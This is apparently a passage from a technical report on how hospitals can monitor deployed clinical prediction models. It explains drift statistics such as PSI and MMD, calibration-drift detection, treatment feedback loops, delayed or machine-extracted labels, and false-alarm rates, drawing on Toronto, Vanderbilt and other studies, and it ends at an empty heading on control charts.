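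Outputs are the easiest thing to monitor, since there may be only one number per patient. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, also suggest tracking how confident the predictions are and how often each diagnosis appears. But the average prediction can stay the same when two changes cancel out, for example if patients get older, which raises their predicted risk, and fewer arrive as emergencies, which lowers it. A hospital that also monitors the inputs would notice both changes.

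### Comparing one variable at a time

The simplest method is to set limits on a count, the share of missing values or a median, as the San Diego sepsis dashboard does. But a median says little about a change in the mix of patients. For that, a hospital can divide patients into groups and calculate the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

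Suppose the share of patients over 65 rises from 40% to 60%:

- over 65: (0.60 − 0.40) × ln(0.60 ÷ 0.40) = 0.081
- 65 or under: (0.40 − 0.60) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = 0.081

The PSI is about 0.16. It would be zero if the shares had stayed the same, and it has no upper limit.

The population stability index (PSI) is an industry standard in banking, where analysts use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble those used to build a credit model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual rule of thumb, in which a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change and anything higher a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper threshold at 0.2. By either rule, a hospital whose typical patient went from under 65 to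 over 65 would get only the middle rating. The thresholds are conventions and were not derived from the point at which a clinical model becomes unsafe.

The usual cut-offs for the population stability index (PSI), such as 0.1, also don't account for the number of patients. Du Pisanie and colleagues cite a statistical result which implies that, when nothing has changed, the PSI will average roughly (number of groups − 1) ÷ number of new patients. With ten equal age groups and 100 patients a month, that average is 0.09, and the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance in more than a third of months. With 10,000 patients a month, the average would be 0.0009.

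The PSI also becomes infinite when a group is empty in one of the two periods. The first patient with a new diagnosis code, such as the one for COVID-19, would cause this. The software needs a rule for such cases, such as merging rare groups or sending a separate alert about any new code.

A significance test takes the number of patients into account, but with large samples it can flag changes that are far too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a population that goes from 50% male to 50.5% male, with 100,000 people in each sample. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the change is very unlikely to be due to chance. A hospital therefore needs to look at the size of a change as well as its p-value. If it tests dozens of variables every week, it also has to correct for the number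 of tests.

The Australian study *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026) shows how the PSI behaves in practice. Williams, Sinha and colleagues trained a model on 133,814 emergency department visits from 2016 and 2017 to predict at triage whether a patient would be admitted. They then tested it on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023, one quarter at a time.

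The PSI for the patient's main complaint was above 0.25 in all but one of the 24 quarters. The model's AUC averaged 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 in the original data, but its calibration got worse. When the researchers added up the predicted risks to forecast how many beds the hospital would need, the average daily error rose from almost zero in the original data to 7.4 beds. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022, but the alert would have been firing in nearly every quarter since 2018, so it wouldn't have helped a model manager work out when the model began to fail. Comparing each quarter with the previous year, instead of with 2016 and 2017, might have shown sudden changes more clearly, though it could miss slow ones.

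### Comparing many variables at once

Checking variables separately can miss a change in the relationship between them. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are over 65 and half take a blood thinner. At first, everyone who takes the drug is over 65. A year later, everyone who takes it is 65 or under. Both shares are still 50%, so the PSI is zero for both age group and drug use, even though the relationship between them has reversed.

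Developers can detect a change by training a second model, called a domain classifier, to distinguish old records from new ones. An AUC of about 0.5 means the classifier cannot distinguish them better than chance. Williams and colleagues got an AUC of 0.701, so the visits after 2017 were recognisably different from earlier ones. The developer can then examine which variables the classifier relied on.

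Another way is to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares patients in pairs. If nothing has changed, an old patient and a new patient should be about as similar, on average, as two old patients or two new ones. If the population has changed, the mixed pairs will be less alike. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, give the formula:

MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

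Here k is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two patients are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = e^(−(distance between x and y)² ÷ 2σ²)

The similarity between two patients equals 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they become more different. The setting σ determines how close two patients must be to count as similar. If the average similarity is 0.60 between old patients, 0.62 between new patients and 0.55 between an old and a new patient, then MMD² = 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12.

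To check whether 0.12 is larger than chance would produce, the software pools the patients and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, recalculating the MMD each time. If only 1% of the random splits give an MMD of 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

The name maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from an equivalent definition, in which Gretton and colleagues search a large class of smooth functions of a patient's data for the one whose average differs most between the two groups. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two populations have the same distribution, so in principle the method can detect any kind of change. But a hospital has a limited sample, and a small change in one of 100 variables can be hard to distinguish from random differences in the other 99.

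Developers usually condense the data before testing it for a shift. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared several ways of doing this on artificial and natural shifts. The best was to run the cases through an already trained classifier and apply a statistical test to its outputs. This is often called black box shift detection because it needs only the outputs. It tends to ignore changes that don't affect the classifier's predictions.

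### The Toronto study of hospital records

Subasri and colleagues tested this combination of classifier outputs and MMD on the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto-area hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. They built a neural network that predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. Its 91 inputs included laboratory tests, transfusions, imaging reports and administrative data.

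They chose the detector by testing several methods on artificial changes, such as added noise. They then divided the real records in ways they thought might cause problems. In each experiment they trained the network on one set of patients, the source, and checked whether its outputs were distributed differently in another set, the target.

The table shows the results. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, falls when more of the patients flagged as likely to die go on to survive.

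| Change tested | Detected? | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | No | Similar for men and women |
| Age | Yes for groups under 65, and more strongly in younger groups | Lower AUC, AUPRC or both |
| Admission from a nursing home or another acute hospital | Yes | Lower AUC, AUPRC or both |
| Academic to community hospitals | No | Model transferred well |
| Community to academic hospitals | Yes | Aged 65 or over: AUC −0.05, AUPRC −0.02. Younger: AUC +0.07, AUPRC −0.26 |
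| More sensitive troponin test (for heart damage) at two hospitals | No | No loss reported |
| Change in the number of BNP tests (for heart failure) at one hospital | Yes | AUC −0.12 for respiratory disease and −0.26 for diseases of the nervous system |
| Change in the number of D-dimer tests (for blood clots) at the same hospital | Yes | AUC −0.12 for respiratory disease, −0.11 for cancer and −0.16 for digestive disease |
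| COVID-19 | Not over the whole period, but yes in April 2020 | Updated model did better than the unchanged one |

The laboratory results are probably the most useful for a hospital. A new troponin test caused no detectable shift, but changes in how often doctors ordered two other tests did. A model manager who watched only for new equipment would have investigated the wrong change. (The article gives conflicting dates for the BNP and D-dimer changes, placing each in both 2015 and 2018.)

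The COVID-19 result depended on the time window. When the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with the earlier data, the detector found nothing. With a rolling 14-day window, it detected the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

Subasri and colleagues report that the shifts they detected reduced the AUC, the AUPRC or both. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that every alert from such a detector would signal harm, since they tested only a handful of changes, chosen because they seemed likely to be harmful. Some of the losses were also measured in patients with one kind of disease at one hospital, so the exact figures are probably unreliable.

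In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, retraining the network when the detector found a shift worked better than retraining it at fixed intervals. Results were best when the detector compared 1,000 hospital stays at a time and required a p-value below 0.01, and the network was retrained on 60 days of earlier data. The 60 days were partly to allow for the time labels take to arrive, because retraining needed labels even though the detector did not. Training for too long on the new data made the network lose what it had learned before.

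During the pandemic, the updated model outperformed the unchanged one, but the size of the gain is unclear. The reported AUC improvement of 0.44 is probably an error, because it would require the old model to be little better than chance and the new one to be almost perfect. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months of data on which they measured the benefit, which would overstate the gain a hospital could expect.

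More training data did not always help either. Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the average AUC by 0.04 at both types of hospital, but a model trained only on community hospitals performed slightly better at community hospitals. Adding community data to a model's training made it steadily worse at academic hospitals.

### Chest X-rays during the pandemic

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), an earlier imaging study, found a shift that had no visible effect on accuracy. It used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a hospital group near Toronto. It is not fully independent of the Toronto study, because the two share several authors and the Toronto study also included two Trillium hospitals.

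The model looked for 14 findings, such as pneumonia. The researchers compared four ways of noticing a change:

- tracking the model's performance
- condensing each image to 512 numbers with a separate neural network, then applying the MMD test
- applying the MMD test to the model's 14 outputs
- combining the 512 numbers with the 14 outputs

The model's average AUC hardly changed when COVID-19 arrived. The combined detector picked up both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with some delay, which was inevitable because each comparison used samples of 500 images from periods of at least 30 days.

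The stable AUC offers only limited reassurance. It was an average over 14 findings that did not include COVID-19, and a model could correctly report a lung opacity without indicating that a new disease had caused it. The labels came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that a shift can also make such labels less accurate. They found that scores for individual findings varied more than the averages did, though these scores were noisy.

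They next created artificial shifts by replacing part of each 4,000-image sample with images from one kind of patient. The combined detector flagged the shift when they replaced 5% of the sample with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but they had to replace 30% when the patients were over 65. They could not explain the difference. If the difference holds elsewhere, such a detector could protect some groups of patients better than others.

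Detection depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the detector picked up extra male patients once they made up an added 40% of the sample, but with 500 images it missed them even at 50%. A large radiology department might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one could need months, by which time some labels might be available anyway.

*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated several hospitals that used a model to predict whether breast cancer will respond completely to treatment. Monitoring each hospital's outputs separately detected shifts better than pooling them, improving the F1 score (which accounts for both missed shifts and false alarms) by 1.4% to 10.3%. Pooling can dilute a local problem. If the share of positive predictions doubles from 20% to 40% at one of ten equally large hospitals, the pooled share rises only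 to 22%. But each hospital has fewer patients than the pool, so monitoring it separately takes longer to produce a reliable result.

### When the data and the accuracy disagree

A shift in patients or data can leave a model as accurate as before. For example, a model might correctly give everyone over 65 a 10% risk of a complication and everyone else a 5% risk. If the share of patients over 65 rises from 40% to 60%, the PSI is 0.16 and the average predicted risk rises from 7% to 8%. The actual complication rate also rises from 7% to 8%, so the predictions are still correct even though the inputs and outputs have both changed. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* seems to describe a similar case, in which the pandemic substantially changed the patient population without significantly affecting the model's performance.

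The opposite case, in which the model becomes inaccurate while its inputs stay the same, is more dangerous. Suppose a model flags 100 of every 1,000 surgical patients as having a 30% risk of infection, and 30 of those 100 get one. The surgeons then adopt a better way of preventing infections, which isn't among the model's inputs, and only 10 of the 100 get one. The predicted risk is now three times too high, but neither the PSI nor the MMD would change, because the patients look the same and the model still flags 100 of them at 30%.

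No label-free method can detect a change that affects only outcomes, because these methods use only the inputs and predictions. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), researchers altered only the outcomes in loan data, and every label-free measure stayed exactly the same. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, the model's precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. A real change in treatment will often show up in the inputs too, for example as a new drug or fewer blood tests, but a hospital can't count on that.

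An alert about a shift is therefore evidence only that recent data differ from the reference data by more than chance would explain. The cause could be a harmless change in the mix of patients, a broken data feed or a real change in the disease. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from online shopping in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, and point out that engineers need information from outside the model, such as error logs and known events, to identify the cause.

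Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, recommend testing separately for any change in the data distribution and for a drop in performance larger than the hospital has decided in advance it can tolerate. The second test normally requires new labels.

The alert can show when those labels are worth collecting and which patients to include. Suppose a model is right for 95% of men and 80% of women, and a hospital checks its accuracy each month on 90 men and 10 women because its patients were once in that ratio. The check gives 93.5%. If 90% of patients are now women, the true accuracy is 81.5%, but the check will still give 93.5% until someone changes the sample. An alert that the ratio had changed would reveal the problem, and the hospital could calculate the 81.5% from its old results. That calculation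 assumes the model is still as accurate as before for each sex, which the hospital can confirm only with new labels.

The hospital can conclude even less from the absence of an alert than from an alert, because too few patients may have arrived for the test to detect a difference.

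## How can it tell from outcomes that predictions have become wrong?

Once a hospital knows what happened to its patients, it can compare the number of outcomes, such as infections, with the number the model predicted. This can reveal errors that leave the model's inputs and outputs unchanged. For example, the model's predicted infection risks can become too high because surgeons have adopted a better way of preventing infections.

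### Counting outcomes against predictions

The simplest measure is the observed-to-expected ratio, which Vanderbilt already uses with its readmission model to judge the quality of care. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%. The model predicts 100 events and 130 occur, so the ratio is 1.3. Whether chance could explain the extra 30 depends on how much the count normally varies:

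standard deviation = √(number of patients × risk × (1 − risk))

The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so the count is about 3.2 standard deviations above expectation. If the model were correct, a count at least this high would occur in only about one in 1,000 such groups.

A smaller hospital with 100 such patients and 13 events also has a ratio of 1.3. But the standard deviation of its event count is 3, so 13 is only 1 standard deviation above the expected 10. If the model were correct, 13 or more events would occur about one time in five. If this hospital treats 100 such patients a month, it needs ten months to gather evidence as strong as the first hospital's.

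Rare outcomes make the wait longer, because the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the expected number of events. About 1% of the veterans in the surgical study by Davis and colleagues died within 30 days of their operations. At that rate, a hospital would need about 11,000 operations to detect a 30% excess of deaths as clearly as it could among 1,000 patients with a 10% risk. In the first test of the study's mortality model, on about 34,000 operations, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.01. Because that interval includes 1, it was still unclear whether the model overestimated the risk of death.

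### Errors that cancel out

In this invented example, the model predicts the right total but is wrong about both groups of patients:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected events | Observed events | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 500 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| 18% | 500 | 90 | 70 | 0.8 |
| All patients | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

A doctor who used these predictions would reassure patients whose risk was three times what the model stated. To find such errors, an ancillary system can fit a calibration curve, which converts each predicted risk into the risk that patients with that prediction actually have. A common form uses log-odds:

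actual log-odds = a + b × predicted log-odds

A perfectly calibrated model has a = 0 and a calibration slope, b, of 1. In the example, a is about −1.2 and b is about 0.4. *Perioperative risk scores* gives a more extreme case of a slope below 1, in which 75% of patients with a predicted risk near 100% have the outcome, as do 25% of those with a predicted risk near 0%. The same model may be reliable for patients at medium risk.

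A calibration curve shows more than a ratio but needs more data, and *Calibration* (2019) warns that samples must be large enough to support one. Checking calibration is worthwhile because it can fail early. In the four systems Kopanitsa followed, it often worsened before any change in discrimination was detectable.

### The Vanderbilt drift detector

If a hospital drew a new curve only once a quarter, a fault that began in the second week would not show up on a curve for more than two months. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) presents the Vanderbilt system mentioned earlier, which updates the curve as outcomes arrive.

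The first part is the dynamic calibration curve. After each patient, the system moves a and b slightly in the direction that would have reduced the curve's error for that patient. In the simplest version:

new a = a + step × (outcome − curve's estimate)

new b = b + step × (outcome − curve's estimate) × predicted log-odds

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the curve starts at a = 0 and b = 1, the step is 0.01, and a patient with a predicted risk of 20% has the event. Then a rises to 0.008 and b falls to 0.989, so the curve now converts a prediction of 20% into 20.4%. If the patient had not had the event, the curve would have converted 20% into 19.9%. As long as one in five such patients has the event, the upward and downward moves roughly cancel. If the true risk rises to 30%, the upward moves outweigh the downward ones and the curve rises.

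This technique is called online stochastic gradient descent. The Vanderbilt system also uses a method called Adam to adjust the size of the steps. Large steps would make the curve jump with every patient, while small ones would make it slow to reflect a real change.

The second part is a stream of calibration errors, one for each patient. Each error is the distance between the model's prediction and the curve's estimate. If the model gives 20% and the curve gives 26%, the error is six percentage points. Comparing predictions with raw outcomes would be much noisier, because the outcome for a patient with a predicted risk of 20% always differs from the prediction by either 80 points or 20, even when the model is right.

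The third part, adaptive windowing or Adwin, tests whether recent errors are larger than past ones. It keeps a list of errors, splits it at different points, and compares the older errors with the newer ones. Suppose the list contains 1,000 errors, of which the first 700 average one point and the last 300 average four. If chance could explain a difference of only two points between groups of that size, the actual difference of three is too large, so the system raises an alert and drops the first 700. While nothing changes, the list keeps growing, which lets the system detect smaller changes. The Vanderbilt version is one-sided, so it raises an alert only when calibration gets worse.

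The system recommends updating the model with data from the remaining 300 patients. Using all 1,000 would mix in patients from before the change, but 300 may be too few for anything except a simple correction. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes the same trade-off for patients in hospital with COVID-19, and uses the most recent 2,000 patients. The Vanderbilt researchers combine their detector with a statistical test that favours the smallest adequate update. The options are to leave the model alone, shift all its predictions by a constant on the log-odds scale, adjust the slope as well, or fit a more flexible curve.

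### How well the detector worked

Davis, Greevy and colleagues report that the system detected calibration drift accurately in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the windows it recommended consisted mostly of patients from after the drift began.

The automatic updates in the veterans' surgical study relied on this detector, so the study provides a larger test of it. The study, by Davis and colleagues, covered 1,567,321 operations from 2014 to 2023.

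| Model | Recalibrations | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2 | 2014, 2018 | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored |
| Readmission | 6 | 2014 (twice), 2017, 2018, 2020 (twice) | Both returned to their initial level or better |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 2014, 2016, 2020 (twice) | Calibration stabilised, accuracy not restored |

Updating all three models every year would have required 30 updates instead of 12. It would also have updated the mortality and readmission models equally often, although one needed three times as many corrections as the other. The table counts only recalibrations, however, so the detector may have raised further alerts after which the test left the model unchanged.

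Some of the early corrections may have fixed errors present from the start rather than drift. In the first test, on 2013 data, the pneumonia model's observed-to-expected ratio was 0.92 (interval 0.86 to 0.99), so it was probably already overestimating risk.

Recalibration also had the side effect of lowering the readmission model's sensitivity below its initial level, whereas without updates it had been rising. Readmissions fell from 9.3% of operations to 7.3% over the decade, so the updates probably lowered the predicted risks and left fewer patients above the fixed threshold of 8.8%. A hospital that recalibrates a model therefore has to reconsider its alert threshold too.

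*Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments* (Davis, 2019), the dissertation behind the detector, presents its methods as groundwork for surveillance tools built into electronic health records. The code is freely available in R and Python. A test on past operations can't show how a hospital's IT team would respond to the alerts. No surgeon saw these models' predictions, so the test also avoids a problem that arises in live use, when surgeons may change a patient's care in response to a prediction.

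### When a useful model seems to get worse

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 40% risk of septic shock, a dangerous drop in blood pressure caused by sepsis, for each of 100 patients. Doctors treat all of them, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 patients go into shock instead of 40. The observed-to-expected ratio is 0.5, and the count is about four standard deviations below expectation. A drift detector would probably raise an alert, although the model's predictions were correct about what would have happened without treatment.

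Acting on that alert could do harm. If the developer recalibrates the model, it will predict a 20% risk for similar patients. If the hospital's alert threshold is 30%, the next 100 such patients will trigger no alerts, and without the extra treatment, 40 of them will go into shock.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how a model's success can make its predictions look wrong. For example, when a model predicts low blood pressure within six hours, clinicians respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, which can prevent it. In their paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues point out that the more effective a model is, the faster its performance will appear to degrade. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* explains that treatment can distort an evaluation even when no model prompted it, if patients in the validation study receive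 more preventive treatment than those on whom researchers built the model.

Discrimination can be just as misleading as calibration. Suppose the hospital also has 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10%, of whom 10 have the outcome. The table shows how the AUC for all 200 patients changes with the way doctors respond to the high-risk predictions.

| Doctors' response to a 40% risk | Events in the high-risk group | Ratio in the high-risk group | AUC, all patients |
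|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 40 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Extra treatment that halves the risk | 20 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Withholding useful treatment because the case seems hopeless | 60 | 1.5 | 0.77 |

The AUC is lowest when the model does the most good and highest when it does harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* similarly concludes that worse discrimination after deployment may indicate a benefit and that a model can cause harm without a decline in performance. The ratio of 1.5 in the last row of the table would at least prompt an investigation. But if the developer recalibrated the model to predict 60%, its calibration would look perfect as well.

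The most reliable way to separate the model's accuracy from the effect of treatment is to hide the predictions from clinicians for a random sample of patients. Feng and colleagues raise the ethical objection that some of those patients might have benefited from a warning. With a small sample, the hospital would also have to wait a long time for an answer. If it hid one prediction in ten, only about 10 of the 100 high-risk patients would be in the sample, and four events would be expected among them.

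### Monitoring the patients who received no extra treatment

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, propose monitoring only the patients who received standard care, because treatment prompted by the model has not altered their outcomes. However, these patients are not typical, since most have low predicted risks, and the group can change as doctors come to trust the model.

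In the earlier example, 100 patients have a 40% risk and 100 have a 10% risk. If doctors give extra treatment to half of the high-risk patients, the remaining 150 patients will have about 30 events, or 20%. If doctors later treat 90% of the high-risk patients, the remaining 110 will have about 14 events, or 13%. The event rate among untreated patients has fallen although neither the disease nor the model has changed. But among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40%, the rate is still 40%. Feng and colleagues therefore compare patients who have the same prediction, which means they monitor calibration rather than an overall measure such as the AUC.

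For this to work, one of two assumptions must hold. The first, conditional exchangeability, is that treated and untreated patients with the same prediction would have had the same risk without the extra treatment. The analysis can also adjust for other recorded facts that influence the decision to treat. The assumption fails if doctors act on something unrecorded, such as how ill a patient looks.

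Suppose doctors treat the 50 sickest-looking of the 100 high-risk patients. Without treatment, those 50 would have had a 55% risk, and the other 50 have a 25% risk. The average is 40%, as the model predicted, but the model would seem to overestimate risk by 15 points if we checked only the untreated patients.

The second assumption, time-constant selection bias, permits such a gap as long as it doesn't change:

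gap = risk without treatment among all patients with a given prediction − risk among the untreated ones

If the gap stays at 15 points and the frequency among untreated patients falls from 25% to 15%, the risk for the whole group must have fallen from 40% to 30%. The monitor can detect the change even though it can't measure the true risk directly.

However, doctors may not keep the gap constant. A doctor who suspects that the model is failing may rely more on personal judgment and so change which patients to treat, at the very time when the monitor depends on that choice staying the same. When Feng and colleagues simulated this worst case, the monitor's chance of detecting the failure dropped by 30%. They consider the worst case unlikely, because doctors would have to know exactly when performance had declined. A partial version seems more plausible, since nurses at Michigan recognised the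 problem with the sepsis alerts within weeks.

Heavy reliance on a model can also slow detection. In another simulation, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the true risks changed mainly among high-risk patients, the monitor took much longer to raise an alarm, because few untreated high-risk patients were left to observe. When risks changed equally among low-risk and high-risk patients, heavy reliance made little difference.

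Feng and colleagues also tested the method on the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model to predict nausea and vomiting after surgery, and counted patients as receiving extra treatment if they were given at least two anti-nausea drugs. They used 200 patients to set a baseline and began monitoring in mid-December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, although the chart suggested that the change had begun in May.

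The researchers assumed conditional exchangeability and did not test it. One possible cause they list is a change in how the anaesthesia department gave anti-nausea drugs. Such a change could have altered which patients counted as untreated, so the alarm might partly reflect different treatment decisions and not a worse model. The researchers also set the probability of a false alarm at 20%, so a single alarm is fairly weak evidence.

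The method still assumes that outcomes are known immediately and that standard care can be clearly separated from extra treatment. A sepsis patient might get fluids at once, antibiotics an hour later and a bed in intensive care the next day, and it isn't obvious which of these should count as extra treatment. If doctors treat every high-risk patient, there are no untreated high-risk patients left to monitor. Feng and colleagues suggest adding other data sources or randomisation in such cases, but randomisation raises the ethical question again.

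### Late and missing outcomes

Even without any effect of treatment, a monitor can give misleading results if it counts patients too early. Suppose a model correctly predicts 100 readmissions within 30 days of discharge, and they occur at an even rate. A check on day 15 would find about 50, giving a ratio of observed to predicted readmissions of 0.5. The opposite error occurs if the software records each readmission at once but waits 30 days to record that a patient stayed out of hospital. The outcomes recorded for patients discharged in the past 30 days would then all be readmissions. The simplest solution is to include each patient only after the full 30 days, which keeps the monitor at least a month behind.

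A proxy label can shorten the wait for outcomes. In the paper on quality improvement, Feng and colleagues suggest that a hospital with a model of 30-day survival could monitor how well the model predicts survival to day five. They argue that such a proxy need not meet the strict standards for substitute outcomes in drug trials, because a false alarm is much less serious than approving a useless drug.

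The hospital can't compare a 30-day risk with the number of deaths in five days, since many of the predicted deaths will come later. It can instead calculate the AUC for five-day survival, or the developer can supply a separate five-day prediction, as Feng and colleagues recommend. Neither method would detect a change that affected only later deaths, such as worse care after discharge.

Late labels also make it harder to repair a model. *Online Probability Recalibration for Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, a thesis on predicting deaths in intensive care, studies how to correct a model's probabilities when outcomes arrive late and only a limited set of recent labelled patients is available. Any correction is then based on earlier patients, and conditions may have changed again since.

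Some outcomes are never recorded, which is especially misleading when the model's output determines who gets the test that would reveal the disease. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients' scans, and biopsies confirm cancer in 40 of those 100 patients. Another 20 patients have cancer, but the model did not flag them and nobody orders a biopsy. In the records, the model appears to have found all 40 cancers, but it found only 40 of 60, or 67%.

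A hospital can estimate the missing cases by checking a random sample of unflagged patients, preferably with something less invasive than a biopsy, such as a second reading or a follow-up scan. If it checked 90 of the 900 and found two cancers, it could infer that there were about 20 among all 900. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, but it is better than assuming there were none.

The model's predictions can also influence the people who assign the label. Feng and colleagues describe an update to a model that predicts delirium (acute confusion) in intensive care patients. Diagnosing delirium involves judgment, so the staff who assessed the patients had to be kept from seeing the model's predictions.

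### Labels extracted by language models

Many outcomes are recorded only in written reports. A hospital can have a language model extract these outcomes, which is much faster than having doctors do it. But even a fairly accurate language model can make a correct clinical model look wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a particular finding on their scans, exactly as the clinical model predicted. The language model recognises 95% of these cases and wrongly reports the finding in 3% of the other 950 patients. It therefore produces about 76 positive labels (47.5 + 28.5), and the observed-to-expected ratio is 1.5 instead of 1. If the hospital knows the language model's error rates, it can correct the figure:

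true frequency = (labelled frequency − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

This gives (0.076 − 0.03) ÷ (0.95 − 0.03), or 5%. To learn the error rates, the hospital needs people to read a random sample of reports, including ones that the language model labelled negative.

The language model's error rates can also change. If a new version cut the false-positive rate from 3% to 1%, the number of positive labels would fall from 76 to 57 and the ratio from 1.5 to 1.1, even though the clinical model had not changed. Before switching versions, the hospital should run the new one on old reports that people have labelled. A new disease or reporting template could have a similar effect without any software update.

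Even a label extracted perfectly from a radiologist's report can be wrong if the radiologist saw the clinical model's answer before writing the report. The report may repeat the model's mistake, and the alerting system will then count the mistake as a correct prediction. The hospital needs a radiologist who has not seen the model's output to read at least a sample of the scans.

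## When should an alert fire, and how many false alarms will that cause?

Every measure of a model's performance varies by chance, so an alerting system needs a rule for deciding whether a change is real and whether it is large enough to matter for patients.

A real decline in a model's performance may be too small to matter clinically. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* reports strong evidence that all the models it covers got worse between January 2017 and March 2019. It then projects the trend to 2030 using net benefit, a measure that weighs patients correctly treated against patients treated needlessly. The projected loss was clinically insignificant for one model and significant for another, yet an alert that fired on any real decline would have fired for both. The projection is weak evidence about 2030 because it extends a straight line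 from only two years of data.

A change that matters may also be too small to distinguish from chance. The Amsterdam model in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* predicts whether a patient's blood culture will be positive. Over a year, its monthly AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, within the limits the researchers had set, and they concluded that performance was stable. But the hospital had only about 250 of these patients a month, of whom about 34 had a positive culture. With so few positive cultures, the monthly AUC would have a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 even if nothing changed. Limits three standard deviations from the average of 0.78 would be about 0.63 and 0.93. If the true AUC fell to 0.70, a drop many doctors would care about, the monthly AUC would fall below the lower limit in only about one month in ten.

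### Why good models are harder to monitor

For case-level alerts, the number of false alarms depends on how often the clinical model is wrong. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of a model's errors and wrongly flags 5% of its correct outputs. Then:

share of alerts that are right = (0.80 × error rate) ÷ (0.80 × error rate + 0.05 × (1 − error rate))

| Model's error rate | Errors flagged per 1,000 outputs | Correct outputs flagged per 1,000 | Share of alerts that are right |
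|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 10% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 5% | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| 2% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 1% | 8 | 50 | 14% |

The monitor performs equally well in every row. When the model makes fewer errors, the monitor has fewer to catch but still wrongly flags about as many correct outputs, so a larger share of its alerts are false. For 80% of alerts to be right at an error rate of 2%, the monitor could wrongly flag only 0.4% of correct outputs. Fang and colleagues' brain-scan monitor had the same problem with negative answers when bleeds were rare.

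The real figures are probably worse than those in the table. A very good model's remaining errors tend to be hard cases. The monitor is also likely to get these wrong, so it may no longer catch 80% of them.

An alert that is right a quarter of the time causes three needless checks for each error it finds. It can still be worthwhile when checks are quick, as with brain scans. If each check means another scan or a call to a specialist, the hospital may do better to drop case-level alerts for that model and monitor its average performance instead.

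### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

System-level alerts have a different problem, because the hospital tests the same model again and again. A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the hospital runs one every week on a perfectly stable model, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

On average there would be 2.6 false alarms a year. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that with daily tests, at least one is almost certain. Many hospitals would test overlapping data, such as the most recent 90 days, so the tests would not be independent. That lowers the chance of getting at least one false alarm, but false alarms then come several weeks in a row, which makes them look more convincing.

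The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. A weekly test at about the 0.1% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm over the year. But the hospital then needs much stronger evidence in any one week, and it must know in advance how many tests it will run. Clinical trials have well-established methods for repeated analyses, but monitoring, unlike a trial, usually has no set end. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) proposes limiting the chance of any false alarm within a moving window of time. A hospital could, for example, allow a 5% chance of a false alarm in any three months. In the paper's simulations, standard corrections were either too strict or let through too many false alarms.

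### Control charts and cumulative sums

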